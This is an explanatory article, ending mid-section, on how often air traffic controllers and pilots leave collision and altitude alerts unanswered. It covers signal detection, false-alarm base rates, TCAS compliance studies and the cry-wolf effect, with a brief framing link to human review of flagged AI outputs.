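# When human operators ignore alerts: the effect on safety in air traffic control and in the oversight of AI

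## How an alert is meant to prevent an accident

An alert is a signal from an automated system that a hazard may be developing and that a person should look or act. In hospitals, nuclear power stations and air traffic control, software monitors for hazards and a person decides how to respond. People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) work in a similar way when software flags an AI system's output or action for them to review. These arrangements depend on the person, but people leave many alerts unanswered, often for good reason, so an unanswered alert is not in itself a sign of danger. Air traffic control is a good place to study how much danger unanswered alerts add, because its recordings preserve both the alert and what the controller said and did around that time.

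Alerts are a backup in a system that has other protections. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe three layers. The first is the planning of routes and flights before takeoff, which keeps most aircraft apart. For example, eastbound and westbound flights use different altitudes. During the flight, air traffic controllers give instructions that maintain a minimum distance between aircraft, called separation. The last layer is equipment on board, which operates mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. Controllers have alerts to help with the second layer, and pilots have different alerts for the third.

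### From converging aircraft to an alert

Take two jets flying towards each other at the same altitude, each at 450 knots. They close at 15 nautical miles a minute. Software on the ground receives their positions from radar and projects them forward. The algorithms vary and are complicated, but Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, reduced them to a common logic in a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Designers set a distance *S* that the aircraft must keep for safety. They estimate how long people need to deal with most critical situations, and choose a look-ahead time *L* at least that long. The software then calculates the distance *D*(*t*) between the aircraft at each projected moment *t*, and the alert activates if

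*D*(*t*) ≤ *S* for any *t* between now and *L*.

If *S* is 5 nautical miles and *L* is two minutes, the alert activates when the two jets are 35 nautical miles apart, because together they will cover 30 of those miles in two minutes. The reference article *Short Term Conflict Alert (STCA)* gives two minutes as the usual look-ahead for this kind of alert, which is called short-term conflict alert in Europe.

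In that time, the controller has to turn from another task to the right screen, read the altitudes of the two aircraft, decide what to do and speak to the pilots. The pilots then have to hear the instruction, acknowledge it and carry it out, and the aircraft takes time to change its path. A delay at any step leaves less time for the later steps.

A longer look-ahead gives controllers more time to act, but it also produces more false alerts. Suppose that two aircraft are heading for the same navigation point from opposite directions, and that one of them will turn 20 degrees left in 12 seconds. Software without access to the flight plan extends both paths in a straight line and raises an alert, although the planned turn will keep the aircraft apart. Allendoerfer and colleagues call this a "false alert but early", because a system that waited a little longer would not have raised it. A shorter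 look-ahead produces fewer of these but more of what they call "hit but late", where the alert is correct but leaves too little time to preserve separation. A late alert can still be useful, because aircraft can lose separation without colliding.

### What controllers and pilots must do

A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are on course to come too close. It appears on the radar display, and in some facilities it also makes a sound. It is meant to draw attention to a conflict that the controller has overlooked or underestimated. Controllers can be slow to notice problems on their own. In a 2021 experiment by Crutchfield and colleagues, expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events. A second alert, the minimum safe altitude warning, warns that an aircraft is about to fly too low over terrain, buildings or antennas.

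Under the FAA rules that Allendoerfer and colleagues quote, a controller who receives a conflict alert must "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay and take appropriate action". The appropriate action may be to do nothing. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, describe two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways that fly almost head-on for a while. The software predicts a collision, but each aircraft is about to turn onto its own runway. Pilots may have agreed to keep clear of another aircraft by eye, which controllers call visual separation, and the software cannot detect that agreement. In other cases the controller has already spotted the conflict and given an instruction that the aircraft have not finished carrying out.

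The controller also has no direct control over the aircraft. When a controller warns a pilot of unsafe proximity, the pilot alone decides what, if anything, to do, according to the FAA order that PointSixtyFive reproduces. A conflict alert therefore doesn't change an aircraft's path until the controller decides to radio a warning and the pilot decides to act on it.

Pilots have a more direct form of protection. After mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, US regulators required large aircraft to carry a collision avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. The current system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), first gives a traffic alert, which helps the pilots find the other aircraft. If the threat grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. According to FAA slides (2012),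 the traffic alert comes 20 to 48 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and the resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before, depending on altitude.

TCAS chooses the instruction in two steps, as Katz and colleagues explain. It first calculates the effects of a standard climb and a standard descent, and selects the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft at their closest point. It then tests the possible instructions in that direction and picks the mildest one that achieves the required distance. Both calculations assume that the pilots begin to respond after five seconds. When the warning is short, a slower response greatly reduces the height gained. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute gains 25 feet a second. With 15 seconds' warning and a five-second delay, it gains about 250 feet before the closest point, ignoring the time needed to reach that climb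 rate. With a ten-second delay, it gains about 125 feet.

For this reason, the rules give pilots far less discretion than controllers. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, an immediate and correct response is essential, and a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". A controller may evaluate a conflict alert and correctly decide to do nothing, but a pilot's failure to respond to a resolution advisory is on its face a departure from procedure, even though TCAS also produces many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace.

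### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory sorts decisions of this kind into four outcomes. Air traffic control has two detectors, the software and the controller, and one can be right when the other is wrong. In the table, a hazard means that the aircraft would lose separation if nobody acted.

| Outcome | The machine | The person |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | Hazard present, alert activates | Hazard present, controller acts |
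| Miss | Hazard present, no alert | Hazard present, controller does not act |
| False alarm | No hazard, alert activates | No hazard, controller acts anyway |
| Correct rejection | No hazard, no alert | No hazard, controller leaves the aircraft alone |

A record of alerts and actions shows an alert and then no response in two cases. In one, the machine scores a hit and the person a miss, so a real hazard goes unattended. In the other, the machine gives a false alarm and the person correctly rejects it, so nothing is wrong. The controller cannot show at the time which case it is, because US ground systems offer no way to enter "seen and dealt with", as Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin point out.

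The balance between the machine's misses and its false alarms depends partly on its threshold, which is the amount of evidence required before it activates. A missed conflict can kill people, whereas a false alarm takes some attention and perhaps causes an unnecessary turn, so designers set the threshold low and accept many false alarms. A better detector can reduce both errors, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

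Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if real hazards are rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 of every 10,000 pairs of aircraft are truly in conflict, and that the software detects 99% of conflicts and wrongly alerts on 1% of safe pairs. It will raise about 10 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts will be about real conflicts, even though it classifies 99% of pairs correctly. If a controller acted on every alert, most of the resulting instructions would be unnecessary.

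Many of these alerts come from systems working as designed. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin distinguish a "true false alarm", in which the system alerts although its own threshold has not been crossed, from a nuisance alarm, in which the system follows its rules correctly but the controller has no need to respond. The parallel approaches produce nuisance alarms. So does a genuine conflict that the controller is already resolving. That case does not fit the table well, because the hazard is real but the alert gives the controller no new information.

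### What "ignoring alerts" can mean

When people say that operators ignore alerts, they can mean at least three things: that one operator took no action on one alert, that operators as a whole respond to a small share of alerts, or that a particular group of operators hardly ever responds. As an example of the second, Allendoerfer and colleagues found no controller response to most of the alerts they examined.

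A low overall response rate does not establish that some controllers never respond to alerts. If ten controllers each receive 100 alerts and respond to 500 in total, each may have answered 50, or five may have answered all of theirs and the other five none. The risk could be very different in the two cases. In the first, the controllers may be picking out the alerts that matter. In the second, an aircraft under one of the five who never respond gets no protection from the alert, however obvious the hazard. Distinguishing the two cases requires records that identify the operator, or at least the shift and position.

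A single alert can also fail at different points. The person may not notice it, even when it is in view. Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, used eye-tracking to distinguish four types of detection when controllers faced warnings. Sometimes the cause lies outside the operator. Accident investigators once found that someone at an FAA facility had muffled the speaker for altitude warnings with paper and masking tape.

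A person may also notice the alert and dismiss it. This is proper if the controller has looked at the traffic and judged it safe, but dangerous if the controller has not looked. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA, 2025) worries that controllers who are used to nuisance alerts ignore or switch off an alert without assessing the risk. Sometimes a controller who seems to have dismissed an alert is only delaying a response. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) examined cases in which controllers waited for more information before responding. A study with a short time limit would count these as non-responses.

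Accident statistics can obscure whether a controller missed an alert or noticed it and did not act properly. In 2006 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, cited 11 investigations in which controllers either did not see or hear an alert or did not take appropriate action on it. A louder alarm might help controllers who would otherwise miss an alert, but it would do little for those who notice it and do not act properly.

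Finally, the person may act wrongly or too late. An earlier version of TCAS gave the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", meaning that pilots should reduce their rate of climb or descent. The reference article *TCAS II version 7.1* reports many cases in which pilots increased the rate instead, and the next version changed the words to "Level off, level off". One crew's error can also weaken the other aircraft's protection. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014), a guide for pilots, explains that the earlier version would not reverse its instructions if one aircraft failed to follow them and the two stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. The guide lists this flaw as a contributory factor in the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, Germany.

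A correct action can also fail to prevent an accident. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The conflict alert had first activated 26 seconds earlier, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart (NTSB, 2026). *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony by the board's chair (Homendy, 2026), describes what followed. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight. Three seconds later he told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor pilot answered that he had the airliner in sight and asked to maintain visual separation, and the controller agreed. The controller was talking to another aircraft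 when the helicopter and airliner collided.

The alert may not have prompted his question, since he recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan of the traffic. About two minutes before the collision, the crew had also told him that they could see the airliner, and he had approved visual separation then too. Conflict alerts in that situation are often nuisance alerts. Wilson (2026) reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that conflict alerts were common at the airport and looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was. The controller roughly followed the rules by evaluating the conflict and giving an instruction, but he wrongly assumed that the crew were watching the right aircraft. A count of unanswered alerts would not include this one, because he spoke to the helicopter about six seconds after the alert began.

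## Counting unanswered alerts and finding the dangerous ones

A non-response is the absence of any visible action on an alert within a stated time, whatever the reason. A missed flag is an alert about a real hazard that needed action but did not get it in time. Non-responses are fairly easy to count from recordings, but missed flags are harder because nothing in a recording marks them.

To count unanswered alerts, or the dangerous ones among them, researchers have to decide which alerts to include, when the clock starts and stops, what counts as an action, and how to judge whether an alert needed one. The results depend heavily on these decisions. In the FAA's study of controllers, starting the clock at a different moment would raise one non-response rate from 62% to about 87%, using the same recordings.

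### The FAA's count of controller responses

In a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, controllers seemed not to have seen, heard or properly answered an alert. FAA managers asked for a study of how and when controllers respond to alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues used recordings from five en route centres, which handle aircraft cruising between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. They selected sectors (blocks of airspace, each with its own controller or team) and time periods, transcribed the voice recordings and synchronised them with the alert data. Their sample contained 607 conflict alerts and 178 minimum safe altitude warnings.

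Their definition of a response was generous. It covered control instructions, advisories to pilots, arrangements for visual separation and coordination with other controllers. Even so, most of the alerts got no response:

| Alerts with no controller response | En route | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts | 62% | 44% |
| Minimum safe altitude warnings | 91% | 61% |

None of these unanswered alerts involved an operational error, which is roughly a failure by air traffic control to keep aircraft the required distance apart. But the recordings do not show which controllers had assessed the traffic and which had not looked at it. The percentages describe alert software that is now nearly twenty years old, so the study is more useful as an example of how to count unanswered alerts than as evidence of how often controllers respond today.

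Low response rates also occur outside air traffic control. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a study of operating rooms in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of alarms.

### When the clock starts and stops

In 67% of the conflicts that the FAA's controllers responded to, they responded before the alert activated. For altitude warnings, the share was 68%. Researchers should therefore count responses from some time before the alert, or the most attentive controllers will look unresponsive. If only responses made after the alert activated were counted, the non-response rate for conflict alerts would rise from 62% to about 87% en route, and from 44% to a little over 81% in terminal control. These estimates are approximate because they apply the overall 67% to both types of facility.

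The time limit for counting an alert as answered should depend on how much time the hazard leaves. Suppose two aircraft will lose separation in 60 seconds, and the pilots and aircraft need 35 of those seconds to carry out an instruction. The controller then has 25 seconds to give it. A study with a one-minute limit would count an instruction given after 40 seconds as a response, even though it came too late.

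Some alerts end before anyone can respond. In the FAA sample, 31% of en route conflict alerts and 36% of terminal ones were very brief. The researchers concluded that either the controller must have already solved the problem or the problem had gone away without action. It makes sense to report such alerts separately.

Counting activations can also mislead. Noise in the radar data can make an alert for a pair of aircraft near the threshold switch on, off and on again. If it activates three times and the controller speaks to the pilots once, a count of activations may record two non-responses where a count of encounters would record none. During a handoff from one sector to the next, the software briefly lists the new sector as responsible while the old one is still talking to the aircraft. A researcher who listens only to the new sector will then miss any instruction the old sector gave to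 turn the aircraft. It is safer to count each encounter once and to check every controller who could have acted.

### Judging whether an alert needed action

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts and 87–97% of altitude warnings were unnecessary or nuisance alerts. They presumably added the unanswered alerts to those that activated after the controller had acted, since this reproduces both ranges almost exactly. That method counts every unanswered alert as one that needed no answer. The same researchers did this more openly a year later in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), where they gave the four percentages in the table above as the shares of alerts that were "unnecessary".

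This is probably right for most of the alerts, but it can't help find missed flags, because it rules them out by definition. If a controller overlooks a real conflict and one of the pilots happens to turn away, the alert is counted as unnecessary. A better procedure is to judge from the radar tracks and the controller's earlier instructions whether the alert needed action, and only then look at what the controller did. Ideally, the people judging the hazard would not know whether anyone had responded.

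Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, came closer to this. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and worked out whether each alert was false, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long the response took and whether the aircraft lost separation. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. This is much lower than the FAA researchers' estimate, mainly because that estimate includes nuisance alerts about real conflicts that the controller was already resolving.

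Wickens and colleagues wanted to know whether frequent false alarms made controllers slower or less likely to respond to real alerts, which is called the cry-wolf effect. They couldn't tell from the total number of non-responses, because false alarms need no response, so a facility with more of them should have more non-responses even if its controllers make no mistakes. They therefore looked at the true alerts separately, and found that facilities with higher false alarm rates did not have more non-responses to them, slower responses, or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert, as in the FAA study.

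This work's main strength is that it separates true alerts from false ones. However, its comparison across facilities has only five data points, so it could easily miss a modest cry-wolf effect. Its measure of action also differs from the FAA's. If a controller warns two pilots about each other and neither changes course, the FAA researchers would record a response but Wickens and colleagues would not. Wickens and colleagues could also count a turn in the radar tracks that the pilot had already planned, which the voice recordings would not show as an action by the controller.

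Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, found a much higher share of false alarms. They reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts that one system in West African upper airspace recorded between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers checked how many aircraft each alert involved and whether they had come closer than the minimum distance. Of the 315 alerts, 229 involved only one aircraft and 29 involved none. The system had combined radar positions badly with the positions that aircraft broadcast, so one aircraft could appear as two tracks in apparent conflict. The other 57 alerts involved two real aircraft, but only two of these alerts met the criteria for a true alert.

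That makes 313 false alarms out of 315, or 99.4%. Diack and colleagues give 99.9% in their summary and 99.99% in the main text, but neither figure matches their counts. By those counts, two of the 315 alerts were real, or about one in 158, whereas a false alarm rate of 99.99% would mean one in 10,000.

The distance check also has a flaw. If a controller responds to an alert and keeps the aircraft at least the minimum distance apart, the check counts that successful alert as false. This problem can affect at most 55 of the alerts, because the other 258 had no second aircraft to avoid. The researchers also have another explanation for those 55: controllers had closed an aircraft's flight record just before it left their airspace. Even if all 55 were successful alerts, about 82% of the total would still be false alarms.

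The study did not measure responses directly. In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they simply inhibited alerts because there were so many. The survey counted people by their usual habits, so it does not show that 27% of alerts went unanswered. Inhibiting an alert on this system would almost always be harmless, but a controller who inhibits alerts without analysing them would also inhibit a true one. Diack and colleagues recorded no incidents, but there were only two true alerts in 11 months, so this is weak evidence that the habit is safe.

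### What zero errors can prove

The FAA's unanswered alerts led to no operational errors. It is possible to calculate how much reassurance this gives. Suppose that a fraction *p* of unanswered alerts leads to an error, and that the alerts are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* unanswered alerts is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

When *n* unanswered alerts include no errors, the highest error rate that still fits the data reasonably well is the one that gives a 5% chance of seeing none. That rate is approximately 3/*n*, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three. With no errors in 300 unanswered alerts, the true rate could still be about 1%, because the chance of seeing no errors would then be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

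The FAA sample is close to this example. If between 44% and 62% of the 607 conflict alerts went unanswered, that is 267 to 376 alerts. The upper limit on the error rate is then between 0.8% and 1.1%. Including the altitude warnings would lower this limit a little.

The real limit is probably higher, because the alerts were not independent. The researchers took them from selected sectors and periods, so many involved the same controllers, traffic and weather. A hundred alerts from one busy shift contain less information than a hundred from different places and days. The FAA's information technology office supplied the data on operational errors, so the zero presumably means no recorded errors.

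Even a rate of 1% can mean frequent losses of separation if many alerts go unanswered. A region with a hypothetical 200 unanswered alerts a day would have two losses daily. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, researchers would have to transcribe the audio for about 30,000 unanswered alerts and find no errors.

The zero is even weaker evidence about the controllers' reliability. The calculation above concerns the share of unanswered alerts that were dangerous, but reliability depends on the share of dangerous alerts that went unanswered, and the sample for that is far smaller. On the FAA's figures, controllers responded after the alert in only about 13% to 18% of conflict alerts, or about 76 to 112 cases. Even if all of these needed action and the controllers missed none, the rule of three implies that they could still miss up to about 3% or 4% of real hazards in the long run. If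 only 20 of the alerts had needed action, the limit would be about 14%. The study therefore can't rule out that controllers miss one real hazard in ten, although it contains no evidence that they do.

Transcribing more ordinary alerts is an inefficient way to find the dangerous ones, since nearly all of them will be harmless. Researchers can instead rank the unanswered alerts by how close the aircraft came, or would have come if nobody had acted, and study the worst cases in detail. They can also work backwards from known losses of separation and check whether an alert preceded each one, as the NTSB did in its 11 investigations. Working backwards is a good way to find unanswered alerts, but researchers can't calculate how often alerts about real hazards go unanswered unless they also count all such alerts in the same period.

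### Pilots and resolution advisories

Pilots must respond promptly to every resolution advisory, so researchers can measure compliance without first judging how dangerous each encounter was. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) did this at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, using the messages that aircraft send to ground radar when an advisory activates. Their recordings, described in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, covered 12 months and more than nine million flight hours in western and central Europe.

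The report covers 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, since a shorter one may not give the pilot time to respond. Of these, 144 could not be assessed because they tell pilots to avoid certain rates of climb or descent, and the radar messages do not include the limits. The rest were put through two tests, Method A and Method B. Method A is a fixed test that compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory requires. Its thresholds come from a guide by the airline association IATA, *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*.

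Experts who saw the first results objected that the fixed test did not account for what the aircraft was doing when the advisory began. Method B, the adjusted test, allows the pilot five seconds to react and then assumes an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet a minute every second. The pilot passes if the aircraft's vertical speed has changed by as much as these assumptions allow, to within 300 feet a minute.

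An aircraft might be climbing at 2,100 feet a minute, close to the average vertical speed the researchers calculated, when the pilot receives the instruction to level off. A pilot who behaves exactly as the standard assumes starts to level off after five seconds. Eight seconds after the instruction, the climb rate has fallen by about 1,450 feet a minute, to about 650. The adjusted test passes this pilot, but the fixed test fails them and may record the response as opposite to the instruction because the aircraft is still going up.

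The two tests gave these results:

| Response | Fixed test, 8 s | Fixed test, 12 s | Adjusted test, 8 s | Adjusted test, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | no such category | no such category | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The adjusted totals leave out 135 level-off advisories, apparently those that lasted less than 16 seconds. Another table in the report includes them, and adding up its entries gives almost the same percentages at eight seconds.

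Two often-repeated figures come from an earlier magazine article by the same researchers, *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020). It reported that pilots followed only 38% of advisories and that after 12 seconds they still flew almost a third incorrectly. The 2022 report confirms the 38% for the fixed test at eight seconds. At 12 seconds, 34% of responses were too weak or opposite to the advisory, slightly more than a third. With excessive responses included, 45% were incorrect.

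The claim that many pilots fly in the wrong direction is much weaker. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder to pilots and controllers, repeated from the first edition that 34% of aircraft had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. In the adjusted test, the figure falls to 1%. Most of the "opposite" cases were aircraft that levelled off late. In one example, the pilots took more than 20 seconds to comply, and the aircraft still passed 952 feet apart vertically. Michalski and Drozdowski think the fixed test may count too many opposite responses, but they want airborne data to confirm this.

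Even under the more lenient test, only 55% of pilots followed the advisory. Just 9% showed no response at eight seconds, while 31% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too little. The 38% figure therefore does not show that most pilots ignore TCAS, because it leaves out weak and late responses as well as non-responses.

### Which advisories pilots did not follow

About two thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off. These often occur when two aircraft are climbing or descending quickly towards altitudes 1,000 feet apart, as their controllers intended. TCAS projects the high vertical speed forward and predicts a conflict that the planned levelling off would have prevented. Because these advisories are so common, they largely determine the average.

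Pilots did much worse with instructions to climb or descend. In the adjusted test at eight seconds, they followed 30% of climb advisories and 34% of descend advisories. They made no response to almost a quarter of each, compared with only 2% or 3% of level-off advisories. Of 38 aircraft in level flight that received an instruction to climb or descend, 24 showed no response. The sample is small, but it illustrates that the non-response rate in a particular situation can be much higher than the overall rate of 9%.

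Allowing more time also had different effects for level-off and climb advisories. With level-off advisories, the number of pilots passing the fixed test rose from 324 at eight seconds to 435 at 12, even though some advisories had ended in between, so the extra pilots must have complied late. With climb advisories, the pass rate barely changed, from 22% to 21%. Under the adjusted test, 35 pilots had not responded to a climb advisory at eight seconds. Four seconds later, 20 still had not responded, two were going the wrong way, and the advisory had ended for the other 13.

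These changes are a little hard to interpret, because the aircraft that still had an advisory at 12 seconds are not a random selection of those that had one at eight. Of the 148 climb advisories, 57 had ended by 12 seconds, and an advisory can end early because the pilot responded well or because the other aircraft moved.

To look for dangerous cases, Michalski and Drozdowski selected encounters in which the aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally and had received only one advisory. Twenty of these advisories were climb advisories. By the adjusted test, pilots had not responded to 17 of them, and in those cases the aircraft passed an average of 297 feet apart vertically. The closest pair were 24 feet apart.

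That finding is worrying, but "17 out of 20" exaggerates the problem because the researchers selected encounters by how close the aircraft came, and a good response can increase the distance enough to keep an encounter out of the group. The 17 cases do establish that some non-responses occurred when aircraft came very close, which the overall percentages could not show.

Non-response was more common in some groups of pilots than in others. By the adjusted test at eight seconds, airline pilots followed 59% of advisories and did not respond to 6%, while pilots of business aircraft followed 40% and did not respond to 16%. The difference is substantial, but the business pilots were far from a group that never responds. One family of small turboprops had nine non-responses in 14 advisories, but 14 advisories are too few to support a conclusion about its pilots.

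An individual pilot's habits are almost impossible to measure this way because advisories are so rare. Drozdowski and Michalski found one for every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years, and only a handful in a whole career. Controllers receive far more alerts, so their individual habits are more practical to measure.

A count of unanswered resolution advisories leaves out flights whose crews can't receive one. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, 0.6% had TCAS set to give only traffic alerts, and another 1.4% had it switched off, out of service or not installed. Their pilots had none of the protection that a resolution advisory provides, so a full account of failures to act should report these flights alongside the compliance rate.

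### Comparing recordings with what operators report

EUROCONTROL also surveyed pilots in 2017. According to Michalski and Drozdowski, a significant number admitted that pilots often do not follow advisories. This broadly agrees with the radar results, but the two methods are unlikely to give the same rate. A pilot who began to climb after seven seconds, and climbed too gently, may sincerely remember following the advisory, even though the radar data show a weak response. Pilots may also describe what they think others do, or leave out mistakes they never noticed.

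Simulator tests can record exactly when a pilot moved the controls, but radar cannot. Radar data may place an advisory several seconds later than it occurred, which matters when the time limit is eight seconds. However, pilots in a simulator know that someone is observing them, and they may expect an emergency that would come only once in several years of normal flying. They probably comply better in a simulator than in service, so a high compliance rate there would not contradict a low one in radar data.

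Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to comply, a question better suited to surveys and simulators than to radar. The common explanation that pilots at low altitude ignore advisories because they can see the other aircraft is probably incomplete. In the radar data, compliance was also poor at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time. Above 29,000 feet, three quarters of the responses to descend advisories were too weak by the fixed test.

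## Finding out why operators do not act

Controllers may leave an alert unanswered because they no longer believe it, because they have already given the necessary instruction, or because they never heard it. A count of non-responses does not distinguish between these cases, although the danger and the remedy differ. To tell them apart, an assessor needs to know how often that type of alert is right, what the operator did before it activated, and whether colleagues behave the same way.

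### Rare hazards

In the earlier example, 10 of every 10,000 pairs of aircraft were in conflict and the software classified 99% of pairs correctly, yet only about 9% of its alerts were real. Researchers call that share the positive predictive value, or PPV. If *b* is the proportion of situations that are dangerous, *H* the proportion of dangerous situations that trigger an alert, and *F* the proportion of safe ones that do, then

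PPV = *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

With equally accurate software, half of the alerts would be real if conflicts were ten times as common, and only 1% would be real if conflicts were ten times as rare. To make half of the alerts real in the original traffic, designers would have to cut *F* from 1% to about 0.1%. Raising *H* from 99% to 100% would barely change the PPV.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) point out that operators rarely know *H* or *F*, but learn from experience roughly how often an alert is real. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, tested how the PPV affects response speed. Their participants did a tracking task while warnings of varying PPV appeared, and earned bonuses for both accurate tracking and fast responses to the warnings. They responded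 quickly when the PPV was high and slowly when it was low, with a mixture in between. According to Manzey and colleagues, quick responses predominated at PPVs of 39% and above, and slow ones at 25%.

Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were close to the best possible for the rewards on offer. A slow response to an unreliable warning is therefore not necessarily careless. Whether it is sensible depends on what a mistake costs. On average, it pays to answer an alert if

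PPV × (cost of missing a real hazard) > (1 − PPV) × (cost of a needless response).

When only 9% of alerts are real (a PPV of 9%), responding to an alert is worthwhile if missing a hazard is more than about ten times as bad as responding needlessly. A collision is vastly worse than ten needless glances at a radar screen, so a controller should still check such alerts. Turning an aircraft needlessly is worse than a needless glance and can create a new conflict, so it makes sense to check before giving an instruction.

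If operators don't respond because real alerts are rare, they should respond least often to the types of alert that are most often false, and operators in the same position should respond at similar rates. A controller who responds to far fewer alerts than colleagues handling the same traffic probably has some other reason.

### The cry-wolf effect in experiments

The cry-wolf effect weakens operators' response to real alerts, so it goes further than a sensible reluctance to act on doubtful ones. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Rice and Corvin, 2020), a literature review sponsored by the FAA, cites the psychologist Breznitz for the term and notes that he also saw some benefits in false alarms.

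Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. The other 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

Matching is a poor strategy for people who can't tell which alarms are real. If a quarter of alarms are real and someone answers a quarter of all alarms at random, they miss three quarters of the real ones. According to Manzey and colleagues, the all-or-none minority of students answered every alarm when 75% were true and none when 25% were. Unreliable alarms can therefore lead a small group to never respond, even while most people still answer some.

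Manzey and colleagues then investigated what happens when people can check an alarm for themselves. In four experiments with 256 participants in total, people monitored a simulated process with the help of an alarm while doing other tasks. The alarm's PPV was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. In the first experiment, participants could not check alarms, and at PPVs of 50% or less most of them left a significant number unanswered. In the second, they could look at the underlying data, although this took time from another task, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. It remained small when the researchers made checking more laborious, but adding another task did affect the result.

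*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found only a weak cry-wolf effect in a task closer to flying. Student pilots kept a cursor on target while a traffic display warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. In each session of about 14 minutes, the alert system made ten misses and ten false alarms for 12 of the pilots, and four misses and 16 false alarms for another 12. The group with more false alarms was about a second slower when the tracking task was easy, but not slower overall. It was also much better at telling conflicts from safe encounters, which the researchers could not fully explain. About 70% of that group's alerts were true, and Wickens and Colcombe warn that the effect could be larger where most alerts are false.

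### Why controllers may not show the effect

The field study described earlier found no sign of the cry-wolf effect among controllers. Its journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), reported the same result.

The ability to check is probably the most important difference between these controllers and the students who ignored alarms. A controller who receives an alert can look at the aircraft's positions and altitudes, much as participants could look at the data in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment. This explanation has good support because Manzey and colleagues varied the ability to check and found it made a large difference. Controllers had also often acted before the alert, so they already knew about the conflict.

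The alerts may also have been too reliable to produce a strong effect. The share of alerts that were true ranged from 42% to 72%, and in Getty and colleagues' experiment, people still responded quickly when the share was in that range. However, Bliss and colleagues found that people ignored many alarms even when half or three quarters were true, so reliability can't be the whole explanation. The alerts were also less useful than these figures suggest, because many of the true ones concerned conflicts that controllers were already resolving.

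Expertise is another possible explanation. In their 2020 review, Ruskin and colleagues attribute the absence of the effect to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the traffic. This is plausible, since a student working for a small bonus has much less reason to check a doubtful alarm than a controller responsible for hundreds of lives. But the field data cannot separate expertise from access to information, because controllers have both. A better test would give controllers and novices the same alarms, with and without the radar display.

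Finally, the effect may exist but be too small for the study to detect. The journal version covers 495 alerts, of which 45% were false. That leaves about 270 true alerts, and controllers had already dealt with some of those. With only five facilities, a correlation between false alarms and missed true alerts would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### What controllers reported after incidents

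Controllers' accounts suggest that the effect sometimes occurs. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary incident reports from pilots, controllers and others. An FAA-sponsored study, *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021), analysed 370 reports that controllers filed between 2015 and 2020 and that mentioned an alarm, alert or warning.

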